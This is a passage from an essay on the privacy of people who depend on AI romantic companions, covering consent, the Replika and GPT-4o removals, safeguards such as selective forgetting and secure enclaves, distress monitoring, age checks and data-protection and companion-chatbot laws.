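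In the most painful case, a chatbot's memory feature had saved notes about a user's social anxiety and about a traumatic experience that had left them unable to have a relationship with a man. The user suggested that the chatbot stop adding memories, then that they delete everything and "rewind the tape". The chatbot "didn't show much empathy", and the user permanently deleted the account. A human friend would also have remembered the trauma, but wouldn't have kept a written note of it.

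The third pattern is confusion about what platforms do. One user couldn't tell whether the company was training on their chats, because the app showed a fully shaded privacy shield and the privacy notice had led them to expect a half-shaded one for the model they were using. Another was alarmed when a system guessed that they lived in Germany. Confused users tended to lump training, moderation and profiling together into a general feeling of being watched.

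The last pattern is difficulty leaving. One user cleared a chat, turned off the character's unprompted messages and archived the chat, but most days still got notifications prompting them to resume the conversation. "I just want old chats to go away forever," they wrote. Others recommended that users switch to their own model, and someone joked that these recommendations were disguised advertisements.

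The study can't show how common these worries are, because the researchers searched for posts about privacy, and so found people who cared about it, and they don't report how many posts fitted each pattern. The posters may also have misunderstood what the platforms were doing. The study is still useful evidence about timing, because apart from the demands for identification, the worries arose mostly after people had signed up and accepted the terms.

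### The argument against consent

One can put the case against relying on a dependent user's consent as follows.

1. Consent is valid only if it is informed, voluntary and revocable.
2. Many users are misinformed about what happens to their disclosures.
3. Dependence makes refusing very costly.
4. Withdrawing can mean deleting the chat history and losing the partner with it.
5. Agreement to the terms therefore doesn't justify wide secondary use of what a dependent user discloses.

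The conclusion covers the use of Dennis's data for training, advertising, sale and whatever else the terms allow, but not the storage and processing that Nell needs to answer him, which he clearly wants.

### What valid consent requires

Consent can be valid even if it can't be withdrawn, as long as the person knew beforehand that it would be final, so the opening premise is a little too strict. A patient can't withdraw consent to an operation after the surgery, and someone who gives a newspaper an interview can't withdraw it after it is printed. But a company that keeps records for years keeps using them in new ways, and it could stop. A fairer requirement is that users can stop future uses and know in advance about any use that can't be undone. Training a model on their data is almost impossible to undo.

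To give informed consent, people need only the facts that might change their decision. Patients can consent to an anaesthetic, for example, though few understand how it works. For an AI partner, these facts would include who can read the chats and whether the company may sell them.

Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, doubts that better privacy policies can achieve even this. Online consent assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they agree, which Nissenbaum considers a fundamental flaw that clearer wording won't fix. Patients can consent to surgery with only a partial understanding because other rules bind the surgeon whatever the patient signs. Nissenbaum wants similar limits online, with norms for each setting about what information a website may collect, who it may share it with and on what conditions.

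### What users know when they agree

Some users are misinformed, like the woman who sent a photo after ChatGPT had told her it wouldn't store it, but many others are not. One of Chiu and Foote's interviewees had researched the privacy rules "from day one". Another assumed that the company kept a copy of anything users deleted. One Reddit user closely read a clause promising that users "retain full ownership" of their contributions, and concluded that the licence they granted the company made the promise hollow.

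The premise is stronger if it concerns timing. When Dennis ticked the consent box, he had told Nell nothing. By the fourth month, the same consent covered what he had said about the night in the hospital, and by the sixth it covered what he had said about his savings and his sex life. Azam and colleagues argue that consent at sign-up is a poor fit for these services because the most sensitive disclosures often come later, after trust and attachment have formed. Even a user who read all the terms couldn't know what they would later disclose, or who would own the company by then.

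By the time someone like Dennis knows what is at stake, he depends on his AI partner and can no longer easily say no if the company asks for consent again. This problem is hard to solve with a better form, because when the company first asked, he was free to refuse but didn't know what was at stake.

### What losing a partner does to people

How hard it is for a user to refuse depends on what losing the partner would be like. Researchers can't ethically take away people's AI partners to find out, but two companies have done something close to that for their own reasons.

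On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. AI partners that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. The forums had about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the update, and 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards. Posts with phrases suggesting mental health problems, such as "I want to die", rose from 4 to 63 in total. Because people were also posting far more, the share of such posts is a better guide, and it rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

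That is a small share, and the measure was crude. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to be about serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned a mental health struggle. But in 32 of the 100, the poster blamed the struggle on changes to their Replika. Some people were truly distressed, though we can't tell from the posts what share of all users were.

Ray Djufril, Jessica Frampton and Silvia Knobloch-Westerwick collected written answers from 29 people who used Replika as a romantic partner. Almost all of them said the change had hurt their well-being and their bond with the AI, according to The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies*. A 36-year-old man said he broke down every night for seven to ten days because "it felt like I lost her". Another compared the change to hearing "let's just be friends" from someone he loved who had turned into a different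 person.

Many of them blamed the developers and saw their Replika as a fellow victim. One man responded by marrying his. This matters for consent because companies sometimes assume that customers who dislike new terms will leave. These users were furious with the company, but leaving would have meant abandoning a partner who, in their eyes, had done nothing wrong.

The sample was small, mostly male and drawn from fan communities, so it would have missed anyone who deleted the app without much distress. PsyPost adds that the survey's anonymity may have made people franker about a relationship that others look down on. Seven weeks after the change, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old partners.

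OpenAI has twice removed GPT-4o, the model behind many romances with ChatGPT. The first time was in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and it brought GPT-4o back after users protested. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still many people.

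Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts made on X between August 2025 and March 2026. Some users were angry about being switched to other models while GPT-4o was still available. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could do this in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI presented the switching as a way to handle these conversations better, but it meant that a user who confided in an AI partner could get a reply that seemed to come from a stranger.

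These posts come from a campaign, so they are weak evidence about the typical user, and some campaigners mainly wanted GPT-4o for their work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), another study of the protests, notes that little research yet exists on how people experience losing an AI companion.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update to their app. Those who imagined that the update had made their companion cold towards them rated their mourning at 51 out of 100 on average, compared with 8 among those who imagined that it had changed nothing. When the companion turned cold but the company offered to restore the old version, the average was 39. Imagined grief is a poor guide to real grief, but the result suggests that the option to go back reduces users' grief without removing it.

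### Whether a dependent user can still refuse

A user who refuses new terms could experience something like what these people went through. It would probably hurt less on average, because a user who leaves at least chooses when. Ma and colleagues interviewed one woman who ended her AI relationship when she began a human one, and another who wrote a farewell story after her partner's creator sold the character.

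Dependence doesn't remove the ability to say no. The Reddit user who described themselves as "very addicted" said that a demand for identification would be "the last straw". The user with the stored memories of trauma also left a relationship they had built up.

Still, these cases don't show that dependent users can refuse whatever they dislike. The self-described addict was announcing a plan, and nobody checked whether they carried it out. They were also reacting to a demand for a passport or similar document, which is hard to overlook. A change that lets the company train on old chats requires only another tap on "accept". Dennis would see the request at 11.40 at night, before he could talk to Nell, and would accept it.

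The premise about refusal therefore holds in a weaker form. Dependence makes refusing harder, by different amounts for different people, and some will still refuse. The company gets the same ticked consent box from users who would have been happy to leave and users who couldn't face the night without their AI partner, so it can tell very little from the box about how free the choice was.

### Taking it back

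Consent can also be hard to withdraw. One man told Ma and colleagues that the only real way to delete his chat history on Nomi.ai was to delete the character. A user in love with the character can hardly do that, because it would mean losing the partner along with the data.

Eleven of the 17 interviewees emphasised preserving the memory of the relationship, even after a breakup. One man moved his AI partner to another service but kept the old data because "that body is still part of her in a way". Choosing not to delete data for this reason doesn't mean the user agrees to let a company use it.

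The link between the data and the partner depends partly on design, which weakens the premise. A platform can let users switch off training and keep their history, as ChatGPT did. One forum member quoted by Pataranutaporn and colleagues knew of people who had transferred their partners to GPT-5, but doubted that it would work for hers. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users were building substitutes before the model's retirement. They could do so partly because OpenAI still let developers use GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But only four of the 14 platforms that Ma and colleagues examined let users export their full chat history, and exporting a copy doesn't delete the original.

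The retirement of GPT-4o also shows that users can lose a partner while keeping their data. They could still read their old conversations but could no longer continue them with the same model. A user who wants the record erased may have to end the relationship, even though a company can end it and keep the record.

Companies can use the same link to argue for transferring records without asking users, as Character.AI did when it announced its sale. But a user's wish to continue a conversation doesn't justify a buyer using the history for anything else.

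### The patient who needs surgery

The best objection to this argument comes from medicine. A woman with a burst appendix may die if she refuses surgery. She is frightened and in pain, doesn't understand the details, and can't undo the operation. Yet her consent is valid, and a surgeon who disregarded it because she was desperate would seriously wrong her. If the threat of death doesn't invalidate her consent, it is hard to see how the prospect of a few bad nights without Nell could invalidate a user's.

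The objection shows that desperation alone does not make consent worthless. However much Dennis needs Nell, he can validly agree to talk to her and to the data storage this requires.

But suppose the form also let the hospital sell the woman's medical records, and the surgeon wouldn't operate unless she signed all of it. She has good reason to accept the operation because she needs it, but selling her records does nothing for her appendix. The hospital would be using her need for one thing to get her agreement to another. Most people would say that she had consented to the operation but not, in any sense that should count, to the sale. Dennis is in a similar position when one tick box covers both Nell's company and the advertising.

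A platform could answer that secondary use of data is part of the service because it provides the funding. Similarly, a patient who agrees to a surgeon's fee in an emergency still owes it. This argument has force, especially for users who couldn't afford a subscription. But one side's need limits what the other may fairly charge. In 1903 an English court considered the case of a tug captain who had offered a ship in danger "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain had agreed, but the court set the bargain aside and awarded the tug £200.

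By the same reasoning, a platform may ask a dependent user for a reasonable price, which could perhaps include some limited use of data. The user's agreement does less to justify a use of data the further that use goes beyond covering the cost of running the service, and the less the user can see or stop it.

### People who choose closeness over privacy

Some users know the risks and accept them. The former federal employee who chose her AI partner over privacy had weighed the trade-off herself and was content with the result. If anyone's consent is valid, hers probably is, even for uses that would appal other people. The argument against consent doesn't invalidate every individual agreement, so protecting her from her own decision would need some other justification.

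Her choice doesn't justify the terms, though. She described two options, talking to her partner without privacy or keeping her privacy and not talking to her partner. She might well prefer a third, a platform that stored the chats and did nothing else with them. Her decision shows how much the relationship matters to her, which a company would exploit if it wanted to ask for more.

Resignation can easily look like this kind of choice, but someone who believes refusing is pointless hasn't really agreed. Chiu and Foote describe users who avoided thinking about the company because worrying would spoil the closeness, and others who assumed their data didn't matter much. One of Ma and colleagues' interviewees thought his personal information was already so public that he had little left to protect.

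Even a user who understands what they are agreeing to can consent only for themselves. Dennis's chats describe the night his wife died and the son who seldom calls, and neither of them agreed to share this information.

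## Safeguards in the product, and their conflict with safety monitoring

A platform could protect Dennis, and the wife and son he talks about, by changing how its product handles his chats, whether or not his consent is valid. Safeguards that aim to change what he types may work if he underestimates the risk, but probably not if he knows the risk and tells Nell anyway because he needs relief. A user in that position needs safeguards that limit what can happen to a message after he sends it.

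### Notices

A just-in-time notice appears when a message looks sensitive, before it leaves the user's device. When Dennis starts describing the hospital, for example, the app could remind him that the company will store the message and that its staff may read it.

Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, tested a privacy notice on ten computer science students, who used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a lease. In the first session, without the notice, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and nobody used the existing privacy settings. In the second session, the notice listed any names, addresses or similar details the students tried to send, and let them remove or replace these. Three students hid everything the notice flagged, five hid some of it, one hid nothing,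 and the tenth hardly used the chatbot. Four also stopped the chatbot from training on their chats, which they could have done in the first session.

Notices can evidently help people who hadn't thought about privacy. A related study, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), suggests that they can also gradually teach people to think about privacy. But its participants were students working with invented data, and they mostly hid details that the chatbot didn't need. Dennis can't leave out the hospital in the same way, because his message is about it.

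The panel did not cover health and financial details, and only one student looked for details it had missed. Another student stopped hiding details after turning off training and memory, so using one safeguard can make people less careful about using others.

A user who already knows the risk learns little from a notice, which appears just when he wants comfort. Zhan and colleagues also found a large gap between people's awareness of privacy risks and what they disclosed to chatbots. A notice would help Dennis more if it had a button that changed what happened to his message, such as "answer this but don't keep it". Even then, frequent notices would interrupt the conversation, and he would soon dismiss them unread.

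### Selective forgetting

A chatbot can use a message to write its reply without saving the message to its long-term memory. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked 146 people about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They sorted the answers into 15 categories, including trauma, sexual information, family matters and emotional vulnerability.

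They then built FENCE, a program that lets users choose once which categories to protect. A small language model checks each message locally, without sending it to an outside company. If a conversation touches a protected category, FENCE keeps it out of memory and deletes it from the app after 24 hours, unless the user decides otherwise.

Fifteen people tried both FENCE and ordinary memory settings, using an invented disclosure based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. With the ordinary settings, only three found the page for managing memories, while seven asked the chatbot to forget the disclosure. With FENCE, twelve better understood what the system would remember. On a set of test messages, the small model missed about 18% of the category labels that human raters had assigned, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong.

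Forgetting would be much more harmful in an AI partner than in a general assistant. FENCE protects all 15 categories by default, and nearly everything Dennis tells Nell falls into at least one, so Nell would remember that he likes football but not that he had been married. Interviewees in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations* saw their conversations as the foundation of the relationship, although some deleted particular ones to shape what the chatbot knew. One person who tried FENCE pointed out that a long chat can contain months of unrelated material, so excluding all of it because of one passage was "not ideal". This matters for AI partners because an entire relationship may take place in a single chat.

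A chatbot could instead keep its memories but choose better moments to mention them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study, describes a companion that abandoned a life-or-death scene in a role-play to soothe the user because it remembered their fear of thunder. Better timing would have prevented the interruption, but the company would still store the information about the user's fear.

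FENCE helps people who disclose anyway, because they don't have to make a decision late at night. One participant described rambling to a chatbot while "half awake". But FENCE mainly protects them from other people who open the account and from unwanted reminders. The replies still came from Google's Gemini over the internet, and Xu and colleagues didn't try to prevent a provider from training on the messages, letting staff read them or leaking them.

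### Short retention, and export with real deletion

A platform could erase the full text of each conversation after, say, 30 days and keep only a short summary for the AI partner to use in later conversations. This protects even users who disclose recklessly, because nobody can leak, sell or demand text that no longer exists. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats in 2025, the company said the order did not affect business customers whose agreements required it to store nothing.

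If his conversations were deleted, Dennis could no longer reread them, and the platform could no longer use them for training or to investigate faults. Deletion can also destroy evidence that a user or his family needs, for instance if the family sues because a chatbot encouraged him to harm himself.

Exporting the history before deletion solves part of this problem. Dennis could download everything to his own computer, and the company would then erase its copy, including the memory notes, the backups and anything its suppliers held. It would also need to confirm the deletion. One participant in the trial by Xu and colleagues deleted something twice from the ordinary version and complained that there was "no notification" that it was gone.

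A dependent user probably won't delete the chat history while the relationship lasts, so it would be better to delete it from the server automatically. The phone could hold the full history and send the server only the passages needed for Nell's next reply, which the server would then erase. Dennis could still reread old chats, and Nell's replies could still draw on them. But he could lose the history if he lost the phone and had no encrypted backup, and anyone who unlocked the phone could read the chats.

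### Training and advertising off by default

With a private default, the company doesn't use chats for training or advertising unless the user opts in. This would suit most people better than a permissive default, since 82% of respondents in the survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) considered chatbot conversations sensitive data.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. Nezhad and colleagues studied ten students, five of whom left the training setting on even after the panel showed them the switch, mostly without giving a reason. One said, "I would opt out of this," then read the company's description and stayed in. If the setting had been off by default, most of the five would probably have left it off.

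The platform gives up useful data and perhaps income, and may charge more as a result. A dependent user benefits without having to refuse anything. But the company still has the chats, and the protection is only a rule about what it does with them, which a new owner could quickly change.

### Separating identity from the chats

A platform can store names and payment details in one system and chats in another, under a random number, and give only a few staff the key that connects them. DuckDuckGo's chatbot service, Duck.ai, similarly removes users' IP addresses before it passes their messages to outside companies.

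Ma and colleagues found that some people with AI partners already try to hide their identities and keep the relationship apart from the rest of their digital lives. A platform can make this separation more thorough, but doing so makes a lost account harder to recover.

This safeguard works even if the user is careless, but only against some dangers. A contractor who reads one message wouldn't learn whose it was, but somebody with months of Dennis's chats could still identify him from the bus depot and the date of his wife's death.

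### Models on the user's device, and encrypted processing

The most private arrangement is to run the language model on the user's own phone or computer. The messages never reach a company, so no company can train on them or sell them. A company also can't retire the partner or change its personality overnight, which is a great advantage for someone who depends on it.

But a phone can run only a fairly small model, which drains the battery and usually writes worse replies. Dennis might find Nell duller. The platform would also have less control over the product, because it could no longer monitor it or switch it off.

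Encrypted processing is meant to combine the power of a server with the privacy of processing data on a phone. One method, homomorphic encryption, performs calculations on data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow for large language models. A more practical method uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip. The phone checks that the enclave is running the software the company promised, then encrypts the message so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The model generates its reply inside the enclave, and the company's staff see only encrypted data.

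Apple has used this approach for some AI features since 2024, and Meta has built a version for WhatsApp. The approach requires special hardware and makes faults harder to investigate. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from such chips by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory. Still, an enclave that keeps nothing afterwards would protect somebody who tells Nell everything far better than any warning could. Apple's and Meta's products are general-purpose, though, and there is little evidence on how well the method would work for a companion app.

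### What monitoring needs to see

Several of these safeguards would also make it harder for a platform to notice when a user is in danger. How much harder depends on what the platform is looking for.

Suicidal intent may be clear from a single message, which software has to read when it arrives but doesn't have to store. Dependence shows only over weeks, so detecting it requires some kind of history, which conflicts with short retention. To find out whether a user is a child, a platform has to analyse behaviour or collect proof of age, which conflicts with keeping identity out of the system.

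Dependence is especially hard to detect. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika for 14 signs of overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings are justified. They found at least one sign in 63% of the conversations, but in fewer than 10% of users' messages. Only 12 conversations contained evidence of harm connected to the relationship. A system that flagged users at the first sign would therefore flag most of them, though few showed evidence of harm.

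Sharing one's private life was the most frequent of the 14 signs. A platform that used this list would partly be treating disclosure as a symptom. Many of the questionnaires have the same problem.

Open language models running on the researchers' own machines detected 12 of the 14 signs reasonably well. They completely missed the other two, which were compulsively returning to the chatbot and feeling no need to talk to anyone else. These are among the signs a platform would most want to catch, but the data contained only six examples of them in total. The researchers had also removed 41 role-play transcripts by hand, and a live system would have to recognise such transcripts automatically.

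A much larger share of alarms would be false in real use than in the test. Nguyen and colleagues tested the models on sets where one message in five showed the sign they were looking for. In the full data, emotional dependence on the AI appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages. A detector that caught 80% of those messages and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would have about the same test score as the best one in the study. Out of 10,000 messages, it would correctly flag 112 and wrongly flag 493, so about four out of five alarms would be false. The real share might be lower, because half of the comparison messages in the test were deliberately hard to tell apart from messages that showed the sign.

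Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to signs that recur and build up, and strengthening the response gradually. This is sensible, but the platform would have to keep a record of each user's signs for weeks.

### What platforms do about distress and reliance

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how it handles these problems. In September 2025, it was starting to send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also planned to let people add trusted contacts.

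The following month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same percentage seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With around 800 million weekly users, each group would have contained more than a million people.

OpenAI also reported that unsatisfactory replies had become 65% to 80% less common across several areas of mental health. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* gives results for two versions of the model on difficult test conversations.

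| Subject of the test | Acceptable replies, August 2025 model | Acceptable replies, October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |

These are large improvements, but the tests measure how well the model replied, not how many distressed people it recognised. They also don't represent ordinary conversations, so a failure rate of 6.7% on self-harm doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 6.7% of suicidal users.

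In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, but a romance with an AI partner can go on for months. In 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which carry information about earlier signs of danger into later conversations. They cover only self-harm and harm to others, not emotional dependence. The summaries may help ChatGPT understand an ambiguous message, but they are also a new and very sensitive kind of record.

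Character.AI announced measures in 2026 to direct people who express suicidal thoughts to support and to strengthen its monitoring of conversations, according to Giella.

Even when a safety system correctly detects a problem, its response can be wrong. In one of the donated conversations described by Nguyen and colleagues, a chatbot encouraged a woman to see a therapist. She answered that she was beginning to hate herself and couldn't afford one. Seeking help is normally good advice, but a platform should also be able to suggest free support.

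### Age checks

In late 2025, Character.AI limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then stopped offering it to them. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative in many respects than those of its competitors.

A ban can protect children without anyone reading their conversations if the platform knows which users are children. The Record reports that Kentucky's attorney general alleges children can bypass Character.AI's ban by entering a fake birthday. The complaint also objects to Stories, a feature that remained open to minors and allegedly included explicit and romantic relationships. The ban didn't remove what children had already written, and a year later the company still held more than two million accounts registered to minors.

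ChatGPT instead estimates who is under 18 from signals such as the times of day people use it, the age of their account and the age they gave at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. If it classifies someone as a minor, it blocks sexual role-play, among other things. Adults can correct a mistake by taking a selfie.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were stuck with the teenage version and thought the age check invaded their privacy. It is unclear how common this is, but even a 1% error rate among 500 million adults would affect five million people. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the estimate can also change, so an established adult user may later have to prove their age.

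Such a mistake is a nuisance for someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes. Someone with an AI partner may find that the partner no longer flirts, and that they must submit a selfie to restore its old behaviour. Many companion app users object to identity checks, but those who depend on their AI partner have a strong reason to comply.

### The risk scores at Character.AI

Monitoring itself creates records about users. According to the Illinois Attorney General's announcement, the chats that Character.AI put up for sale were linked to "risk scores Character.AI gave users that it flagged". The announcement doesn't explain whether a high score meant that a user might be suicidal, might be a child or had broken the rules.

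A score can be easier to misuse than the conversation behind it. It would take people too long to read 21 million users' chats, but anyone with the database could sort those users by score in seconds. If the scores reflected distress, a dishonest business could use them to find people who were easy to exploit. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this.

The company's reply to its critics, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, doesn't mention the scores. There is a legitimate reason to transfer them, since a new owner might otherwise fail to recognise users in danger. But if the scores are transferred, the old limits on their use should apply to the new owner too.

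### Rescue and silence

The best argument for monitoring is that a user may tell only their AI partner that they want to die, so only the platform can respond. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. His mother's lawsuit, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, alleges that he had grown deeply attached to a Character.AI character and withdrawn from other activities. In 2025, state attorneys general told AI companies that their access to user interactions made them "the most immediate line of defense" for children, as quoted in Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'*.

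This is a strong argument, though nobody knows how many lives such monitoring saves. OpenAI's figures show better replies, which may well help, but they don't cover what happens to the person after the conversation.

However, people who feel watched may leave or stop talking. The returning soldiers who spoke to a virtual interviewer reported fewer symptoms on the official form that went into their records than they did to the interviewer. Forum users in the study by Azam and colleagues discussed moving to other services for privacy. Some might run a model with no safeguards on their own computer. Others might stay but avoid words that trigger an alert, and they would lose both the platform's help and the relief of telling someone.

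The evidence for this is also limited. The soldiers weren't talking to AI companions, and people who threaten to leave a service often stay. Most people consider chatbot conversations sensitive, yet millions confide in chatbots anyway, so monitoring probably won't drive away most users. The risk is greater for the few topics where users expect serious consequences.

People probably care more about the consequences of detection than about the detection itself. A user might welcome a helpline number but dread a police visit or a permanent note in their file. OpenAI recognised this in August 2025, when it said it might report serious threats against others to the police but was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Platforms can therefore reduce the conflict by detecting danger with as few other consequences for the user as possible.

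### Designs that reduce the conflict

The most direct way to protect privacy while monitoring for danger is to do the monitoring on the user's own device. Apple already does this with nude images on children's phones. The phone analyses the picture and can blur it without sending it to Apple. A companion app could use a small model on the phone to look for suicidal messages, then show a helpline and offer to ring someone, without reporting anything to the company.

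A small model will miss more than a large one. In tests by Xu and colleagues, a model small enough to run locally found about 82% of the sensitive categories in messages, compared with 94% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a much larger model on Google's servers. The tests didn't cover suicidal intent, but they give some idea of how much more a small model might miss. Running a larger detector inside a secure enclave could narrow the gap.

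A phone could also track dependence privately, so the company would have no score to sell. The phone could show Dennis that he had talked to Nell every night for a month and had tried to open the app 14 times during an outage, and he could decide what to do about it.

To verify age, an outside service could check an identity document and tell the platform only that the user is over 18. The platform would never see the user's name or photograph, but the user would have to trust the outside service.

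A company may have good reason to keep a safety record, for example to check that its alarms work. It could record only the date, the type of concern and what the app did, store this separately from the chats, give only safety staff access and delete it after a fixed time. It should also bar the use of the record for advertising or training, and its sale, and an independent auditor could check that it complied. These limits would make it harder to study long-term patterns, and the company's own rules might not survive a bankruptcy. Automatic deletion would be harder to undo, because a buyer couldn't recover records already deleted.

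Researchers have not yet properly tested these ideas with people who have AI partners. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 sources and proposed safety checks for AI companions. They describe these checks as an agenda for evaluation rather than a validated standard.

### One message under two designs

On the anniversary of his wife's death, Dennis tells Nell, his AI partner, that he doesn't want to wake up tomorrow. Months earlier, he had mentioned his sleeping tablets. A platform built for central monitoring would handle this differently from one built for privacy.

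In the private design, his phone stores the chat history. It sends the new message and a few relevant passages to a secure enclave, which generates Nell's reply and keeps nothing.

| | Central monitoring | Private design |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the message | A large model on the company's server | A small model on his phone |
| Whether it can take the tablets into account | Yes, from the stored history | Yes, from the history on the phone |
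| What Dennis sees | A kind reply and a helpline number | The same, with a button to ring someone he has chosen |
| Who else may find out | A moderator, and possibly the police | Nobody, unless he agrees |
| What the company keeps | The message and a high risk score in his profile | An anonymous count of how often the helpline appeared |
| What a buyer could get | The message and the score | The count |
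| Most serious failure | He learns to hide such thoughts, or a stranger misuses the record | The phone misses the danger, or he ignores the helpline and nobody comes |

If Dennis means to act that night and ignores the helpline, central monitoring may give him another chance, but only if a moderator reads the message in time, judges it correctly and gets help to his address. If he is grieving but safe, which is more likely, the same system leaves him with a label that he doesn't know about and can't correct.

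The private design seems better for most adults, as long as its detector is good enough and the app responds well. The argument for alerting someone else is stronger for children, who may be unable to judge the danger and usually have a parent who can step in.

While he is well, Dennis could also make the private design safer by naming his son as a contact. He would agree that the phone may message his son if it detects serious danger and Dennis doesn't respond. The message would ask his son to ring him that night, without mentioning Nell or what Dennis had told her.

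## Legal duties towards emotionally vulnerable users

A platform has little reason to build the private design if keeping everything is lawful and cheaper. Whether it is lawful depends on where the user lives. In Milan, Dennis would have strong rights over his chat history but less protection against Nell's pleading. In Sacramento, the company would have to respond if he mentioned suicide, but no chatbot law would stop it from encouraging him to depend on her. In Shanghai, the company would have duties concerning both his data and his dependence, and it might shut Nell down to avoid those duties.

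### Data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone in the EU to whom a company offers a service, whatever their age or state of mind. The company needs a legal basis for using personal data, must explain what it uses the data for, and must often erase it on request. The rules are stricter for "special categories" of data, which include data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. To use such data lawfully, an AI partner app would realistically need the user's explicit consent.

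In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules also cover information that reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly. Dennis's sexual messages and his sleeping tablets clearly qualify. His loneliness and his life insurance money probably don't, unless they reveal something about his health. The GDPR doesn't protect his late wife, because it doesn't cover the dead, though individual countries can add their own rules. His son has rights over the data the company holds about him, but can hardly use them because he doesn't know that Nell exists.

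Consent under the GDPR must be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. According to the regulation's preamble, consent isn't free if a person can't refuse or withdraw it without detriment. A dependent user could argue that losing an AI partner is a detriment. The argument is promising, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

Italy's data protection authority has used the GDPR against Replika twice. In February 2023, it ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, warning of risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025, it fined the company, but for violations unrelated to dependence. A company could therefore correct all of those violations and still run an app that makes adults dependent.

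The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it wouldn't normally apply to what Dennis tells a companion app about his tablets. About twenty states have general privacy laws. California's law lets people delete their data, stop its sale and limit the use of sensitive details, but they mostly have to ask. It also doesn't count a transfer in a bankruptcy as a sale if the new owner uses the data in line with the law.

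Washington State's My Health My Data Act is stricter. It covers mental health information, including conclusions a company draws from other data. A company needs consent to collect more of this information than the service requires, and a signed authorisation to sell any of it. Individuals can sue under the act. This law also makes an exception for bankruptcies.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC accused it of sharing users' health information with advertising platforms. The FTC has also made companies destroy models. Jones describes two such orders, one in 2022 against WW International and its Kurbo programme over models built on the data of children under 13, and another against the photo app Everalbum over biometric data. A case like Dennis's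 would be harder because he ticked the consent box, and the FTC would first have to show that the company had deceived him or treated him unfairly.

### Emotional safety

American states have passed most of the laws that deal with the conversation itself. By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

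New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion in terms that fit Nell well. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025), a companion is a system designed to simulate a lasting relationship, including a romantic one, by retaining information from earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The legislature thus made memory part of the definition, but the law does not limit what the company does with the information it retains.

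Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires companies that offer AI companions to tell users that they aren't talking to a human. They must do this at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that, though the opening notice is required no more than once a day. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* also requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

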